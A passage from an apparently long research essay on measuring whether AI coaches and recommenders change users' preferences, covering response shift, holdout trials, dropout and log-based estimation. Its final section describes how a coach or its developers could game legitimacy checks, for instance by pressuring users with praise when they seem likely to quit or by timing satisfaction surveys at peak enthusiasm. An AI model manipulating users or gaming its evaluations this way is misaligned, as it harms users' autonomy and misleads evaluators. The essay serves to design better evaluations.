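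In an earlier interview study by the same team, knee patients saw their original scores after giving their remembered scores. They generally explained the difference by saying their frame of reference had changed, rather than by blaming their memories. This supports the idea of a response shift, but people are good at explaining discrepancies after the fact. Marmura and colleagues acknowledge that no valid method separates changed standards from faulty memory.

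Trackers offer a partial check on memory that knee surgeons lack. Researchers could ask the walker to recall January's step counts as well as January's enjoyment, and compare the recalled steps with the log. Accurate recall of steps wouldn't prove that the walker remembered enjoyment accurately, but poor recall would be a reason to doubt it. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* suggests a similar check for interviews, in which researchers compare the accounts people give of the same events on two occasions.

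The then-test has a deeper problem when the change might be value capture, because it relies on the converted self's standards, as the final reward objective does. Suppose the walker rated January's slow walks 8 at the time and rates June's fast ones 8 now, but looks back and gives the slow walks 5. The ordinary change is zero, while the adjusted change is a gain of 3 points. A company could advertise that gain, although the walker may just have come to judge slow walks by their length.

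Sébille and colleagues describe a method that suits this problem better, in which people rate a short description of a situation, called a vignette, at different times. The walker could rate "a slow evening walk with the neighbor, with many stops to talk" every three months. If the rating fell from 8 to 5, the walker would value the same evening less than before, even if their stated values hadn't changed. The method doesn't rely on memory, although the walker might rate an imagined evening differently from a real one.

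It is unclear how common or how large response shifts are. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, of which 87% detected at least one response shift. But the studies found only 16% of the 4,868 possible shifts they tested for. Researchers found changed standards in 39% of their tests when they used the then-test, and in 16% when they used structural equation models, which check whether answers to related questions still fit together in the same way.

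The typical change in standards that the then-test detected was about 0.2 standard deviations. That is small, but a change in enjoyment after months of tracking might be small too. A study that only compared ratings before and after could therefore mistake changed standards for changed enjoyment, or miss a real change in enjoyment because a change in standards offset it.

### Did the system cause it?

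To learn whether a tracker or coach caused a change, researchers need to know what would have happened to similar people without it. A randomized holdout provides this comparison. Chance assigns some people to go without the system, or without one part of it, while the others use it. Suppose a trial finds these average daily steps:

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked users | 6,000 | 8,500 | 5,400 |
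| Controls | 6,000 | 6,200 | 6,100 |

The effect is the change among tracked users minus the change among controls:

during: (8,500 − 6,000) − (6,200 − 6,000) = +2,300

after: (5,400 − 6,000) − (6,100 − 6,000) = −700.

Tracking added 2,300 steps a day while it lasted, and afterward people walked 700 fewer than they otherwise would have. A company that stopped measuring when people returned the device would see only the gain. Researchers would need enjoyment ratings to explain the loss, as in any withdrawal test.

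The loss is also harder to detect than the gain. If individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 2,500 steps and each group has 100 people, the margin of error is about 690 steps. That is small compared with the 2,300-step gain but almost as large as the 700-step loss. Each group would need about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 700 steps.

The result also depends on what the controls have. Researchers need some way to count the controls' steps without changing them, such as a sealed pedometer with a cover story. *A Wearable Activity Tracker Intervention With and Without Weekly Behavioral Support Emails* avoided this problem by relying on people's own reports of their activity, which may be inaccurate. A more informative trial of the walker's coach would have five groups:

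1. A hidden counter that people believe measures something else.
2. A hidden counter that people know is counting their steps.
3. A visible step count.
4. A visible count with goals and prompts on a fixed schedule.
5. A visible count with goals and prompts that a learning algorithm chooses.

Comparing neighboring groups would show the effects of being counted, seeing the count, receiving prompts and having an algorithm adapt those prompts. Kanwal and Tran make a related distinction between the actions that an AI system learns and the interface that its designers set. This distinction matters for responsibility because a streak counter could change people even if the algorithm behind the prompts had no effect.

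Real trials seldom separate these causes. *Promoting physical activity in worksite settings* tested an online program that came with a pedometer, but had no pedometer-only group, so it couldn't rule out that wearing one had helped. *The Effect of Wearable Tracking Devices on Cardiorespiratory Fitness Among Inactive Adults* comes closest to testing a hidden display. Participants wore a tracker during two periods, and the researchers asked them not to use it actively in one of them. They averaged 8,196 steps a day in that period and 9,178 in the other.

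Asking people not to use a display is a weaker test than hiding it, because some may look anyway. Trials in which the same people try both conditions can also miss lasting changes. If people use the tracker first and it changes what they want, they carry the new preference into the comparison period.

**Contamination.** People in the control group can buy their own trackers. If 30% of the controls in the example did so and responded as the tracked users did, the measured gain would fall from 2,300 steps to 1,610. If 20% of the tracked group also stopped wearing their trackers and lost the whole benefit, the measured gain would fall to 1,150. Researchers should still compare the groups as randomly assigned, because people who keep wearing a tracker may differ from people who don't.

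In recommender systems, people in a control group can be affected within the service itself. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that a company's main system shapes users' behavior, what becomes popular and what creators make. When the company tests a new system on a few users, the new system learns from data produced under the main one, and creators have no reason to adapt to it. The test may therefore poorly predict what would happen if everyone used the new system. Similarly, comparison with a small holdout group might understate a recommender's total influence, because the main system has still influenced the friends and creators around the people in that group.

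Dropout can hide a harmful effect, because people who dislike tracking are probably more likely to quit. Suppose everyone in the tracked group starts at 6,000 steps, and 40% leave the study before the final measurement. Those who left now average 4,200 steps, and those who stayed average 6,200. The average for the whole group is 5,400, a loss of 600 steps, but the researchers measure only those who stayed and see a gain of 200.

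Losses on this scale happen in real studies. *A Bit of Fit* recruited 46 teenagers and had usable activity data from 43 at the start, 32 at week 7 and 27 at week 14. In the police study, the number of people with usable step data fell from 118 at week 6 to 87 at eight months. People who quit also remember tracking differently. In *Users' experiences of wearable activity trackers*, 81% of current users but 51% of former users believed they had been more active while wearing a tracker. Researchers should therefore try to follow up with people who quit, and treat quitting as an outcome.

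Value capture may take years to show, and few trials last that long. A company could keep a small holdout group for years, but it would have to draw the group from new users, because existing users may already have changed. It could also randomly vary when people start, so that researchers could compare people with three months and two years of use in the same season. Either design would delay or deny a useful product to some people, which is easier to justify for a streak counter than for a program that helps heart patients.

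### Estimating the change from logs

Companies already have large records of what their systems showed people and what those people chose. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes using such records to predict, before anyone uses a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

The method assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices. A neural network learns to estimate each user's next preferences from their history, so that the estimates, combined with the rule, predict what the user chose. To test a new recommender, researchers simulate its suggestions, predict the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. They compare the resulting preferences with those the user would develop under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

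Carroll and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network estimated users' preferences almost as well as a method given the true rules by which the preferences changed. It was less accurate at estimating how much harm a recommender did. It estimated the unrestricted recommender's value at 1.28, compared with −0.08 by users' initial preferences, but still ranked it below the penalized one.

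With real users, nobody can look up the true preferences. If the assumed choice rule is wrong, the network may predict choices badly, which was a useful warning in the simulations. But this warning won't appear when two explanations predict the same choices, as they did for the walker while the display was always on. The method also works best with records from many different recommenders. Random recommendations are an odd baseline, since a person who saw only random videos might also change, for example by losing interest in videos.

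Later work tries to get more causal information from ordinary records. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that many AI systems already choose partly at random, so their everyday use contains small experiments. To analyze these experiments, a company has to record a specific alternative the system could have shown and how likely it was relative to what the system did show. For example, an AI coach might be twice as likely to send a message about streaks as one about scenery. If the company records both messages and those odds, researchers can compare what people did after each.

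The approach resembles a micro-randomized trial and has a similar limit. It can show how people responded to one message instead of another. But after a thousand choices of message, most users will have received much the same mixture, and there is no group without the coach to compare them with.

It can also be hard to tell why past choices predict later ones. Someone who watches a thriller every week may have acquired the taste from the first one, or may always have liked thrillers. The service would be partly responsible for the viewer's taste only in the first case. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, draws on economic models designed to separate these explanations by allowing for differences in taste between people.

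A company can draw wrong conclusions even from complete records if it doesn't use all of them. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that common engineering practices lead systems to ignore information that influenced both what they recommended and how people responded. For example, if a coach sends more prompts on sunny days and its analysts leave out the weather, they will credit the prompts with walks that people took because of the sunshine.

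### Was it legitimate?

An experiment could show that the coach made the walker care more about distance, but not whether the change deserves respect. The kidney study has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Some people came to rely on fewer features, and Keswani and colleagues can't tell from the choices whether these people had worked out their beliefs or grown tired. They argue that a system should follow the first kind of change and may need to ignore the second, so researchers should also collect people's reasons.

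Four kinds of record can help show whether a change was legitimate: what the system disclosed, how easily the person could stop, what reasons they gave, and what they thought of the change later. Little published work examines how a system could game these records, so the possibilities below are inferences from how such systems are scored.

Disclosure is the easiest to document, because a company can keep a copy of every notice it displayed. It is also easy to fake. The company could bury the coach's aims in a long agreement, or explain them only after the user had come to love streaks. If it tested many versions of a notice and kept the one most people accepted, it might choose the one people understood least. A better test is whether users can predict what the coach will do. For example, the walker could say when they expect a prompt and what it is meant to achieve.

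A company can measure how easy it is to stop using a feature by counting the steps needed to switch it off and the number of people who do so. But a low quitting rate may mean that users are happy or that they dread losing a streak. A coach could also offer an obvious "off" button and still send its warmest praise whenever someone seemed likely to press it. An evaluator could test for such pressure by offering users a week off at random times and guaranteeing that their streaks would survive. If some people still couldn't bear to stop, that would be evidence of a difficulty in stopping that the button alone doesn't reveal.

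The reasons people give for a change can show whether they used their own judgment. But people whose coach tells them every day that brisk walking protects the heart may simply repeat that message, and a chatbot could help users write better justifications than they would have thought of themselves. A useful check is whether people change their behavior when a reason stops applying. Someone who says they walk for their health should be willing to stop if a doctor tells them to rest a sore knee.

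Later review has the weakness of all hindsight tests and is also hard to carry out. Kanwal and Tran, who require endorsement at the end of a fixed period, leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and which parts of the experience people should be able to reconsider. They also note that the result depends on when the period ends. A coach that could choose the date might ask users the week their enthusiasm peaked, or ask only those who had stayed. An outside evaluator could fix the dates in advance, include people who had quit, and show everyone a log of how the coach had tried to influence them.

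All these records are more trustworthy if they don't affect the system's reward. If a coach were rewarded when users said they felt free to stop, training would favor whatever made them say so. Keeping the answers out of training would help, but developers who tried ten versions of a coach and released the one with the best answers would still be selecting for whatever produced those answers.

Evaluators should also compare the records with one another. The man with the 400-day streak might have read a clear notice, have an "off" button, give health as his reason and say he is glad he started. But if his knee hurt and he still turned down a week off that would have protected his streak, that refusal would be better evidence about his freedom to stop than the other four records together.
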